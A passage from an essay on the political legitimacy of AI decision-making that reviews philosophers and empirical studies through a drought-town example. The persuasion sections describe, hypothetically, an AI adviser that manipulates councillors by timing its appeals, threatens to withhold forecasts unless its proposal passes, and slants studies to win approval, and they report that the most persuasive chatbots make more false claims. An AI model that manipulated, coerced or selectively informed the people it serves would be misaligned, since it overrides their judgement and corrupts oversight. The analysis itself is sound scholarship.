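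This standard counts against coin-flipping as well as rule by the wise. Estlund points out that a coin flip gives everyone the same chance of affecting the result, which is zero, but nobody would accept laws made that way. People want a procedure with some tendency to get things right. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A properly conducted trial is better than guessing at finding the guilty, and its verdict binds the jailer even when the jury is wrong. He argues that democratic laws bind people in the same way, because democracy does better than chance and is the most reliable procedure that no qualified view can reject. A more accurate procedure might exist, but it would lack authority if a qualified view could reject it.

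Mulligan argues that the demand for general acceptability would rule out democracy as well as epistocracy, since reasonable people can also doubt that their fellow voters are competent. Estlund concedes part of this. He writes that his argument can't defend equal votes by claiming that some group has special insight, and he isn't sure that votes should always be equal.

One can also doubt the third premise without a theory of acceptable justifications. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, notes that different procedures may have different options available, so the less expert body may get the better result. Suppose the machine imposes the ideal quota of 150 litres, and a fifth of residents, who had no say in it, go on using 250. Average use is 170 litres, and the reservoir lasts 132 days. If the council votes for a less ideal quota of 155 litres and only one resident in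 twenty ignores it, average use is about 160 litres and the water lasts 141 days. The machine could prevent the overuse by shutting valves, but it would then have to justify coercing residents as well as deciding for them.

### Can a track record settle the matter?

Most of Estlund's case against human experts concerns hidden bias. Suppose a society gave graduates extra votes and then corrected for imbalances of race, class and gender among them. Someone could still suspect that a damaging trait was more common in the group, perhaps one that nobody can measure or has thought of yet. Estlund argues that this suspicion is reasonable, given the history of privileged groups, and that this is enough to block the scheme.

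An AI system might answer some of these suspicions better than graduates can. Engineers can give it the same case a thousand times, changing only the applicant's district or surname. They can also test it on the past thirty years of weather records and publish every error. If it built up a long public record of accurate forecasts, a resident who rejected them because computers are unlucky would not have a qualified objection.

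Still, a record is weaker evidence than it looks when the failures that matter are rare. If a system sets forty weekly quotas without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about one week in fourteen, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If most of those weeks were wet, the record is little evidence of how the system performs in a drought. A new version of the software may also behave differently from the version that set those quotas.

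Some of the system's decisions also can't be scored. Anyone can compare a forecast with the water level, but the town would need an agreed standard of fairness to count how often the system chose the *fair* quota, and qualified people disagree about that standard. A gardener who accepts every forecast can reasonably deny that the system is an expert on whether gardens matter more than laundries. So by Estlund's test, a public record could make an AI generally acceptable as a judge of facts, and perhaps of technical choices whose goals everyone shares, but hardly as a judge of the goals.

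Estlund's theory also contains an argument that might support giving an AI authority. He holds that people can be under an authority they haven't consented to if refusing consent would have been wrong. It might well be wrong to refuse a system that could prevent a town from running out of water. Hall argues in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* that this reasoning would bind people to whichever procedures solve such problems best, which need not be democratic. To resist that conclusion, Estlund would have to rely on general acceptability. Even if people had a duty to obey the system, it would not automatically follow that the system may enforce its decisions. In Estlund's own example, a person who owes a friend help may be bound to follow the friend's instructions for cleaning a garage, but the friend may not use force.

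### The case for rule by the competent

The American philosopher Jason Brennan thinks Estlund's objection doesn't defeat epistocracy, because an epistocrat doesn't have to claim that knowing more entitles anyone to rule. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* presents his reply that ignorant or irrational people should not hold power over *others*. Similarly, a defendant can object to a jury that slept through the trial without claiming that the cleverest person should decide the verdict. Brennan develops this into a principle of competence, which holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith.

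This is a better argument than the one from expertise, because it starts from the people who suffer from bad decisions. If the drought council ignored a well-tested forecast and set the quota by looking at the clouds, the households whose taps ran dry could fairly complain about how it had decided, even if they had voted for the council. But the principle sets only a minimum standard of competence, which a body can meet while being less competent than the best available machine. A council that reads the forecast, questions it and sets a defensible quota meets that standard, even though the machine might have done slightly better.

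*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) goes further and defends giving an AI the power to make policy. Sætra argues that a society first works out its fundamental values, and policies are good or bad by those values. The society should adopt the best policies, and in some areas of science, engineering and economics an AI is better than people at finding and enacting them. He assumes this last premise and says that the AI of 2020 couldn't support such a system. To test the idea, he imagines a "magical decision box" that has outperformed human experts in rigorous trials and made no known major errors, though nobody understands how it works. He then considers five objections.

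| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need to take full part in politics to be satisfied. | Few do so now. Debates about basic values might be easier to join than debates about policy. |
| People won't see a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. | They would choose its goals, and could help to design its algorithms. |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. | That would rule out much existing technology, down to brake assistance in cars. |
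| Nobody can understand the system's reasoning. | Politicians already rely on experts they can't follow. People can judge the system by its results. |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for the decisions. | The makers could be liable, or a human council could supervise the system and answer for it. |

Several of these replies compare AI rule with government as it is, and those comparisons have some force. A citizen who has never met the official who sets her tax rate would lose less to AI rule than a member of an ancient assembly would. But Sætra treats the legitimacy objection as a prediction about what people will believe, and participation might persuade them that the system is legitimate without settling whether it is. His replies on understanding and responsibility also need more than a comparison with present failings, since it may be wrong in itself to leave people without an explanation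 or anyone to hold to account. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* takes the middle view that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public.

The defence depends mostly on the division of labour between values and policies, which is also its weakest part. If the drought town votes that quotas should be fair to households and protect jobs, it still hasn't settled how many litres of water a job is worth, and that rate determines whether the laundry closes. A system that sets the rate makes a large political choice. If the residents set it instead, along with every similar rate, they do most of the deciding and leave the system only the arithmetic. Sætra himself accepts that technical questions are also political.

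His conditions are demanding too. Humans must keep control over society's direction, watch for bias and unintended effects, and be able to step in or reduce the system's role. He cites machine-learning models that failed during the Covid-19 pandemic because they had learned from normal behaviour. He also warns that giving an AI power gives some power to its makers, most of whom want profits. His technocracy is therefore less radical than its name suggests, because humans could override the AI's decisions.

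### If the machine really did govern better

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. He distinguishes several proposals that such a question could cover. A chatbot called Alisa tried to run for the Russian presidency in 2018. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a personal bot that would learn its owner's views and negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" that would infer the public's wishes from its purchases, searches and travel.

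Lechterman doubts all three. A politician has to bargain, persuade and manage people as well as answer questions. People's late-night clicks may be a poor guide to what they value. Both the bots and the data would bypass public debate, in which people discover that some of their preferences were mistaken. In the drought town, meters might show that a man waters his lawn every evening, but not that he'd gladly stop if his neighbours did too.

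He then imagines a system with none of these faults, an "algocrat" that has read everything and governs by its own judgement of justice. Someone who values democracy only for its results would have to hand over power to it. Egalitarians, who value democracy because it gives nobody a higher rank, might have trouble resisting too, because the algocrat isn't a member of society, would claim no social privileges, and would leave all humans equally without power. Estlund, quoted by Landa and Pevnick (2019), objects that epistocracy permanently subjects some people to the rule of certain others, which doesn't happen when a majority wins a single vote. Under an algocrat, no group of people would rule another. Landa and Pevnick add that the defence of direct democracy doesn't automatically apply to representative democracy, since representatives rule over those who elected them.

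The egalitarian argument still applies as long as people own, train and update the algocrat. If a company can change what the algocrat values, the company's directors have a power that other residents lack. Only a system beyond anyone's control would avoid this inequality, and few people would find such a system reassuring.

The last defence of democracy that Lechterman considers is that people have an interest in authorship of their laws. Laws that don't come from their own agency may leave them alienated from their society, even if the laws serve them well. He admits that it is unclear how much this interest matters, and that many people might trade it for a large reduction in injustice. The trade seems easier to accept for the pressure in the water mains than for whether the town keeps its market gardens, because a resident can regard the town as her own without having had any say over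 the pumps.

### Heeding and obeying

A council heeds a system when it seeks the system's output before deciding, treats that output as a reason to believe something, and can explain why if it decides otherwise. It obeys the system when it acts on the output in place of its own judgement. A system's better judgement is enough on its own to justify heeding it. If the system predicts the reservoir better than anyone else, the council ought to consult it, and Brennan's principle explains why households could complain if it didn't. The gardener and the laundry owner can both accept this, because neither gives up a say in what the town should save.

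The case for obeying an AI needs more than the AI's better judgement, and Raz supplies most of the rest. The case holds where the goal is settled, the system's record can be checked, and second-guessing would make things worse. If a water main bursts at three in the morning and the system orders the pumping station to close a section, the engineer on duty should close it before forming a view on the order. If the council has authorised such orders in advance, the engineer's duty to obey comes from the council's authority, just as a promise to follow counsel turned it into command for Hobbes. The council delegates because the system is accurate, and would lose that reason if the accuracy declined.

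Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, identifies a limit on this reasoning. An expert's authority is justified as a remedy for some weakness in the people who obey, such as unreliable judgement, and the remedy works only if a policy of obeying isn't subject to much the same weakness. Engineers who obey a system because they can't calculate pressures in their heads can still see whether the flooding has stopped. But a council that obeys the system on quotas because its members can't assess a water model would have to assess one to know when to stop obeying.

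## Do citizens lose something when a machine decides instead of an official?

When a machine replaces an official, citizens may lose something besides the official's judgement. Suppose the drought town lets households apply for water above the quota, and a resident who has dialysis at home asks for 150 extra litres a day. The council's exemptions officer used to decide such requests, but the council has now bought a system that decides them exactly as the officer would have. Every household gets the same amount of water as it would have under the officer, so if residents still have a complaint, it can't be about who got the water.

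### The same decisions, a new power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, explains that such a complaint is possible because power that runs only one way, even when its results are good, exposes people to wrongful interference, places some above others, and takes away their control over their common life. Such power therefore has to pass Lazar's three tests: what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it.

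Keeping a dialysis patient alive during a drought would pass the first test. To pass the second test, the power must stay within set limits and follow rules that people know in advance. It must treat similar cases the same way, and people must be able to see the evidence against them, contest the decision and replace those in charge. For the third test, Lazar assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation.

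A good enough result can outweigh a failure on the second or third test, but only if a less objectionable method would not do as well. Even then, some ground for complaint remains. If the machine makes the same decisions as the officer, the town does equally well on the first test but may do worse on the other two.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) concentrate on the third. They describe legitimacy as a relation between those who decide and those subject to the decision. A company that already has the legal power to hire and fire doesn't need a new justification just because it starts using software. But if automation changes the parties to the relation, or the power one of them holds, it creates a new relation that the old justification doesn't cover.

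American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. Judges also began to exercise their own power partly through scores they couldn't fully examine. Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Before, anyone who wanted to do that had to go through legislatures and courts.

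The philosopher Himmelreich argues that AI creates no such need for justification, because governments use it in systems that are already coercive and it doesn't make the coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion isn't the issue, because people can become subject to someone new even when that amount stays the same.

The drought town shows when this reply works. If council staff write the council's own exemption rules into a program, it is hard to see who the new party would be. If the supplier decides how much medical evidence is enough, it holds a power that nobody in the town gave it. This is hard to notice while the decisions match, but the supplier could change the threshold in the next update. Stone and Mittelstadt are less convincing when they also count a "substantially different" decision-making process as a new relation. They don't say how different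 it must be, and a council that moves its files from paper to a spreadsheet surely needs no new mandate. A more workable test would be whether the change lets someone alter outcomes who couldn't before.

The system itself might be the new party, since Lazar argues that a system can hold power in its own right without being morally responsible for its decisions. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) gives the example of Claude, a language model that its maker, Anthropic, trained on a written "constitution". The first version contained overlapping and conflicting principles with no ranking, so the model did most of the interpreting. If the town's system worked like this, the council wouldn't recover all of the officer's power by taking over the software from the supplier.

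### An explanation citizens can use

Lazar argues that governing power must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that the people who authorise it must be able to find out whether someone is using it properly and has the right to do so. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the constable can't prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed.

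On this view, the town owes explanations mainly to its residents as a body, not only to the applicant. A dialysis patient who gets the water may have no complaint, but the other residents still have a right to know who is ruling them and how. The town must be able to explain its decisions when asked, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but it doesn't have to explain every decision to everyone. Often an explanation of the whole system will do.

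Such an explanation covers the rules the system applies, the data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change to the input would reverse the result, and who made which choices. Lazar's example of a hidden rule is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It had improperly averaged their incomes, which a class action exposed. For the water system, the council could publish the medical criteria, resubmit old applications with only the applicant's district changed, and record who approved each version. Changing one input is a limited test, because a model can often infer a trait such as race from other data.

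Many people think accuracy matters more than explanation, just as a patient would rather have a treatment that works than one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that patients can accept some treatments nobody fully understands because medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that patient and doctor share. The exercise of power often has none of these. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts another arrest, nobody will learn what the defendant would have done if released. The water system falls between these cases, since hospital records would show whether refusals had made people ill, but not whether the extra water was worth more to a patient than to a market gardener.

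Another reply is that officials are opaque too, and often invent their reasons afterwards. Lazar answers that citizens need to know what evidence the official used, what procedure they followed and what rationale they gave, not what they privately thought. But this answer also helps the case for machines, as Lazar recognises, since an institution can supply the same information about software. In one respect it can supply more, because the council can run the same application through the system twice with one detail changed to see whether the decision changes, while an officer would remember the first version.

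Much of the loss therefore comes from secrecy and careless purchasing, which a council can avoid. The remaining problem is that even experts can't reconstruct some models' reasoning. Lazar compares a community that relies on such models to a person who makes every choice by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. Publishing the procedure doesn't fully answer this objection, because residents would know how the system reached its decisions but wouldn't know any reasons they could accept or reject.

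### Someone who has to answer

Officials can also be held accountable for their decisions. In *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, an interview from the Swedish research institute IFFS, the political scientist Eva Erman says that every demand for legitimacy needs a matching demand for accountability. If an AI makes a wrong decision, she says, it must be possible to hold a human "somewhere in the chain" accountable. She finds it very difficult to see how an AI could legislate in a democratically legitimate way. She places policy-making, and then routine administration, below legislation on a sliding scale, and her working hypothesis is that different kinds of decisions may have to meet different standards.

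Erman also sees advantages in automation. She describes humans as extremely biased, and thinks AI could reduce corruption because it doesn't do favours for friends. Machines may also be easier to correct. If the officer wrongly refuses the dialysis patient, the council can reprimand her, but her successor may make the same mistake. If the system wrongly refuses him, one correction can cover every later application. This could be an improvement for someone who values accountability mainly because it prevents errors. But a software update wouldn't satisfy a patient who also wants someone to admit that the refusal was wrong, or voters who want someone they can remove.

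The obvious remedy is to put a person in charge of the machine's decisions and hold that person responsible, as Albania's Constitutional Court did in principle, but the supervisor could then take the blame for a system that they only partly control. The legal scholar Karen Yeung gave this warning in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which Susienka quotes in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She wrote that supervisors could become "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. An officer who signs 300 machine decisions a day would be in that position.

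It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they can control. The councillors chose the system and can suspend it. The supplier set the thresholds, and the officer can be asked only about the cases she had time to read. Lazar wants explanations to separate these contributions, with an audit trail linking each decision to the public's authorisation. A town that kept such a trail would always have someone to answer for the system, but often nobody would have personally judged a particular application, which hardly matters for a parking permit.

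### Someone who grasps what is at stake

Whether a machine or an official decides might matter a good deal to a dialysis patient. Susienka argues that something is missing even when the machine's decision is correct and someone is accountable for it. She is concerned with doctors, judges and citizens, whose roles already give them duties to particular people. She thinks a man sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision-maker who understands what the sentence means for his life, endorses it personally and tells him about it, which she calls bearing the moral weight. If nobody does this, he is denied recognition respect, Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. An official who reads out a machine's conclusion doesn't give him that respect, because the official has made no judgement.

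Susienka argues that a court run by AI would not treat people as equals merely by treating them all the same, because it would not recognise any of them. She grants that AI systems resemble agents in pursuing goals and responding to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness and the shared vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. Even a machine that could bear the weight of a decision would not have the relationship to citizens that they have to one another.

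Some of Susienka's supporting claims are too strong. She objects that AI judges people by statistics about others like them, and says probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". But if nine in ten patients with a certain condition die without treatment, a doctor has learned something important about the next one. The exemptions officer also relies on what she has seen in earlier cases, and a language model might read all of a long letter that the officer would skim. Susienka's main claim doesn't depend on this objection, since it is meant to hold even when the machine and the human agree.

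A more serious difficulty is that many officials don't feel the weight of their decisions either. An officer with eighty files a day and a target to meet may refuse the patient without thinking about what happens next. Replacing that officer with a machine then removes only the chance that she might have stopped to think. Some applicants might also rather describe their illness to a machine than to a neighbour who works for the council. Recognition is therefore a reason to keep human decisions where officials have the time and power to attend to the person. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and wants public debate to settle which ones.

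Susienka's argument about recognition has little bearing on the weekly quota, which singles nobody out. But she also argues that handing over decisions harms the people who hand them over. Those who apply a rule see what it does to others, and this keeps them asking whether the rule is right. An officer who has to refuse a tenth dialysis patient may go to the council and demand a better rule, while a system that gives the same answers will keep refusing patients. The council could program the system to report clusters of refusals, though someone would still have to find them troubling. Susienka draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies begin to break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for them. Her prediction that automation will weaken that sense is plausible but needs evidence.

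### A say in the decision

People may also want to have made the decision themselves, or at least to have authorised it. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines Landru, an AI that drafts laws using data on the whole population's views. Nearly everyone agrees that its laws are better than the politicians'. Politicians start adopting its proposals, and eventually voters hand all policy to Landru in a referendum. If all we want from government is good laws that respond to public opinion, we should welcome this.

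Slater thinks we would give up our autonomy as a group. He compares this to an assistant ordering new furniture without being asked. The employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, she wouldn't be wronged, but she still wouldn't have made the decision. Slater relies on the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, in which people decide what is valuable and live by it, and their decisions make them responsible for how their lives go. Landru's citizens get the laws they would have wanted, but aren't responsible for them in this way.

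The argument applies to more than machines. Slater first uses it against lottocracy, Alexander Guerrero's proposal to have about 300 randomly chosen citizens legislate on each area of policy. The exemptions officer wasn't elected either. She got her authority from the council, and it isn't obvious why the council couldn't authorise a system in the same way. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes one possible answer from German constitutional law, under which public power should be linked to the people both by a decision of the legislature and by an official whose appointment can be traced back to parliament. Software can apply a statute, but it isn't an appointed official. The requirement has exceptions, for instance for private bodies with superior expertise, but they need explicit justification.

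Slater's remedy is to hold regular votes and give the public the reasons for each policy. A vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would be too infrequent, while requiring a vote on every detail would rule out everything except direct democracy. He doesn't say what frequency between these would be right. The reasons needn't be simple enough for everyone to understand, since some citizens can explain them to others. For legislation, this remedy makes Landru close to an adviser, because it proposes laws and the public ratifies them. The remedy restricts AI less in individual cases, since the town could vote on the exemption rules and let a system apply them.

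Stone and Mittelstadt also favour democratic authorisation, after finding problems with two alternatives. Consent rarely works, because people often don't know that a system is judging them, and a defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use one. Public reason, the idea that power needs a justification no reasonable person would reject, works better for basic rights than for details. It can't settle how many people a court may wrongly detain to prevent one crime. A democratic process can settle such questions while people still disagree, because it gives each person equal influence.

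Voters still have to know what they are authorising, and with language models this can be difficult. In a 2025 experiment, Engel and his colleagues gave four models, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, three versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. When this meant diverting a runaway trolley, all four chose the sacrifice more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge, or giving up a patient who would otherwise survive, Claude seldom chose the sacrifice, while the other three often did. The researchers then told the models which moral theory to follow. Gemini's answers changed readily, Mistral's changed somewhat and Llama's hardly changed, while Claude tended to avoid reasoning based only on the total benefit.

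Newer models may answer differently. But if the town voted to have a language model "weigh medical need fairly", the resulting policy could depend on which supplier's model it used, and further instructions might not correct that. Residents would know better what they were authorising if the council tested each model on difficult applications and published the answers before the vote.

### What people accept

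Whether people accept a machine's decisions is a separate question from whether they should. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment on how legitimate people consider such decisions. In April 2019 they recruited volunteers from a German online panel and kept 572 after quality checks. Each volunteer read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. In one version politicians decided alone, in another an AI system decided alone, and in a third the AI made suggestions and politicians passed them. All three groups saw the same budget.

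| Measure, on a five-point scale | Politicians alone | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part and have influence | Baseline | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| The process is fair and appropriate | Baseline | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| The decision will achieve its goals (average score) | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.15 |
| Acceptance of the decision | Baseline | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

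In one experiment, people thought less of the same budget when a machine alone had set it. The effects were modest, and politicians also scored low, at about 1.9 out of 5 for citizens' influence. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, as 59% had a university-level education, and they took part more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to what people would say now about a system they use every week.

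Volunteers rated the mixed arrangement almost as automated as the AI deciding alone, at 4.2 against 4.5 out of 5, but accepted its budget as readily as the politicians' own. They did see a larger role for politicians in it. Still, the result suggests that a final human vote may be enough to win acceptance even when a machine has done most of the work. If so, people could accept decisions even when nobody had really checked the machine's proposals.

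According to Engel's summary, later research has found that people's attitudes to algorithms depend on context and design, whereas early research found that people simply dislike them. He cites a 2026 study by Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach, which found that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. This fits Lazar's case for explanation, though a false reason might also make a decision seem fair.

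Engel also describes a laboratory experiment on how much people value having a say, which he and two colleagues published in 2024. It did not involve AI. Participants did tedious work for money and paid a 30% tax, which went to charities from a list of ten. They could pay a little to gain influence over which charities received it. The more influence a scheme gave them, the more they would pay for it and the more honestly they paid the tax. But most also expected the others to choose charities according to their own preferences. The researchers concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the outcome they preferred. If citizens feel the same way about government, many might give up their say to a machine that reliably gave them what they wanted. Slater could accept this prediction and still think they would lose something valuable.

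Public approval can also rest on mistakes. Stone and Mittelstadt note that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct became known. They expect approval to be especially unreliable for automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, computers seem objective, and suppliers keep their methods secret. They still think public opinion matters, because institutions need support and losing it can force them to change, as campaigns against sweatshops did with Nike and Apple. But if the drought town's system ran for ten years without a scandal, most residents would probably come to trust it, even if no one had ever voted on its thresholds.

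## When does an AI's persuasion respect the people who decide?

A vote can authorise an AI system or ratify what it proposes, but the system may have influenced the vote. Suppose the drought town's council is considering a pipeline from a river in the next valley. The council already gets forecasts from its AI system, and one councillor suggests letting the system argue for the pipeline too, first in the council chamber and then in private chats with residents before a referendum. The system would only persuade, and people would still decide. Whether they decided for themselves would depend on how the system changed their minds.

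### From reasons to threats

The system gives reasons when it tells a councillor how much water the pipeline would carry and what it would cost, and she can check the figures and argue back. It selects facts when everything it tells her is true but leaves out that the river also runs low in a drought. It nudges when it prepares the voting form with "approve" already ticked. It manipulates when it has learned that she gives way when tired and anxious, and sends its appeals at midnight. It threatens when it warns that the forecasts will stop unless the council approves the pipeline.

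Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion mainly by whether the influence is hidden. They define persuasion as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. Persuasion is almost always acceptable and coercion almost never is, but people usually know when someone is persuading or coercing them. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the other person decides. The influence is covert if that person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it. A lie is one kind of manipulation, because it steers someone through a false belief. The midnight messages contain no lie, but they would be manipulative if the councillor couldn't easily find out why they came at midnight.

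Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, or as pressure too mild to count as coercion. By the first definition, a chatbot that openly tries to make residents feel guilty about their lawns may be manipulating them. Susser and colleagues would call this a failed attempt at manipulation, since residents who see the tactic can allow for it.

Their test also helps to judge the selective use of facts. A leaflet headed "The case for the pipeline" is one-sided, and its readers know that. The same selection of facts in a briefing that the council takes to be complete is a hidden influence, and comes close to manipulation if the selection was deliberate. Having one system both advise the council and campaign is risky because its readers may not know which job it is doing.

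In *Online Manipulation* (2018), the same three authors argue that manipulation undermines a person's autonomy, which liberal democracy is supposed to respect. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test the claim. A councillor whom the system tricked over one vote may still be able to weigh reasons, and may use that ability to complain later. But one vote can be enough to get the pipeline built, so the town would have a grievance even if every councillor could still weigh reasons.

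### Nudges and hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made nudging popular in 2008. They define a nudge as any way of arranging a choice that predictably changes what people do without forbidding an option or much altering their economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria can nudge customers towards fruit by putting it in front of the chocolate cake. Susser and colleagues summarise Thaler and Sunstein's defence as follows. People respond to even the subtlest cues, so nobody can design a choice without influencing it, and designers might as well use that influence for people's benefit. Something has to come first on the cafeteria counter, just as something has to come first on the town's ballot paper.

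Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, objects that many nudges bypass a person's reasoning by deliberately exploiting mental shortcuts, which she thinks shows contempt for people able to run their own affairs. She also reports critics' fears about the motives behind nudges. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to test whether emotions spread between them.

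Yeung's main concern is the hypernudge, a nudge that a system keeps adjusting to each person as new data arrive. A speed hump is a fixed nudge, so it slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers. Google Maps follows the driver's position and the traffic. If the driver ignores a suggestion, it offers a new one from where she is now, but it never forces her to turn. It also learns from everyone else's journeys, and a company that runs such a system can influence millions of people at once. In the drought town, the ticked box is a fixed nudge, like the speed hump. A hypernudge would be a voting app that reordered the arguments for each resident, tracked which ones held their attention, and timed its reminders accordingly. Yeung doesn't think that asking each user for consent is enough to make hypernudges legitimate.

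Susser and colleagues take a position between the two. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels work openly and help people think. Placing fruit at eye level is plausibly manipulative, but its benefits might still justify it. The ticked box is a borderline case on this view, since everyone can see the tick but few people notice how it affects them.

A ballot paper must have some order, as the defenders say, but that doesn't justify a system picking a different order for each resident to get a yes. The town can draw the order by lot instead. Voting also differs from choosing lunch. A customer who takes the fruit usually wants to be healthy, so the nudge serves a goal she already has. Residents disagree about what would benefit the town, and the referendum is how they settle it, so anyone who nudges them towards a yes has answered the question for them. Someone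 who likes the cafeteria's fruit display can therefore reject the voting app and still welcome a reminder of polling day sent to everyone.

### A slanted study with no false report

An adviser can also get the decision it wants by choosing what to study. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much influence this can give, using the example of a prosecutor who decides what to investigate before facing a judge. Their numbers also fit the pipeline.

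Suppose the pipeline has a 30% chance of being worthwhile, and the council will approve it only if the evidence raises that chance to 50% or more. Without a study, the council says no. A perfect study would find the pipeline worthwhile 30% of the time, so it would win approval 30% of the time. The adviser wants the council to approve the pipeline whether or not it is worthwhile. The adviser can win approval more often with a lenient study that reports "worthwhile" for every worthwhile project and for three in seven of the others.

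Imagine 100 proposals like this one, 30 good and 70 bad. The lenient study reports "good" for all 30 good ones and for 30 of the bad ones. A council that hears "good" knows the proposal has a 50% chance of being good, and approves it. It approves 60 proposals, half of them bad. Nobody has filed a false report, and the council knows exactly how the study works.

No study could get this council to approve more than 60 proposals, because at least half of those it approves must be good and only 30 are.

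If a good pipeline gains the town £1 million and a bad one loses it £1 million, the council should approve a pipeline only when it is at least as likely to be good as bad, as this council does. The town would gain £30 million over the 100 proposals with perfect studies, but with lenient ones it gains £30 million from good pipelines and loses £30 million on bad ones, so it is no better off than if the council had rejected every proposal unread.

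A lenient study might simulate the pipeline only in years of average rainfall. Every good pipeline would pass, and so would the bad ones that fail only in a drought. The finding that "the pipeline meets demand in an average year" would be true, so a fact-checker would not catch the slant, which comes from the choice of years.

An AI adviser that chooses the scenarios, the data and when to stop looking has this kind of influence, even if it has no preference for building pipelines. If engineers rewarded a system whenever the council accepted its recommendations, training could favour lenient studies without anyone intending it. The model also makes the generous assumption that the council understands the study's design and calculates correctly. If the study always reported "good", a council that simply believed it would approve all 100 proposals.

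The council can protect itself by committing in advance to a higher standard. If it refused every proposal with less than an 80% chance of being worthwhile, the adviser could get at most 37.5 in 100 approved, and only one in five of those would be bad. The council would have to keep to this rule even when a proposal seemed more likely than not to be worthwhile, which is hard for politicians who want to be seen building something. It could also choose the scenarios itself, or let an opponent of the pipeline commission a second study, since an opponent would have good reason to rerun the 60 approved proposals with drought years included.

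### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Yeung and Susser et al. wrote before chatbots were good at political argument, and they expected influence to come largely from personal data. In experiments since then, it has come mostly from facts or claims that look like facts.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

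Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the user's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Using personal information about the user added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

Training a model to persuade made a larger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. By comparison, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore have a strong persuader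 even if the leading companies refused to supply one.

The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

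The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If the number of claims matters and their falsity doesn't help, a more truthful system might persuade just as well. However, the most persuasive models in this experiment tended to be less truthful.

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections. In the American experiment, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then chatted with a model that argued for one of the two, picked at random. They knew the model would try to persuade them.

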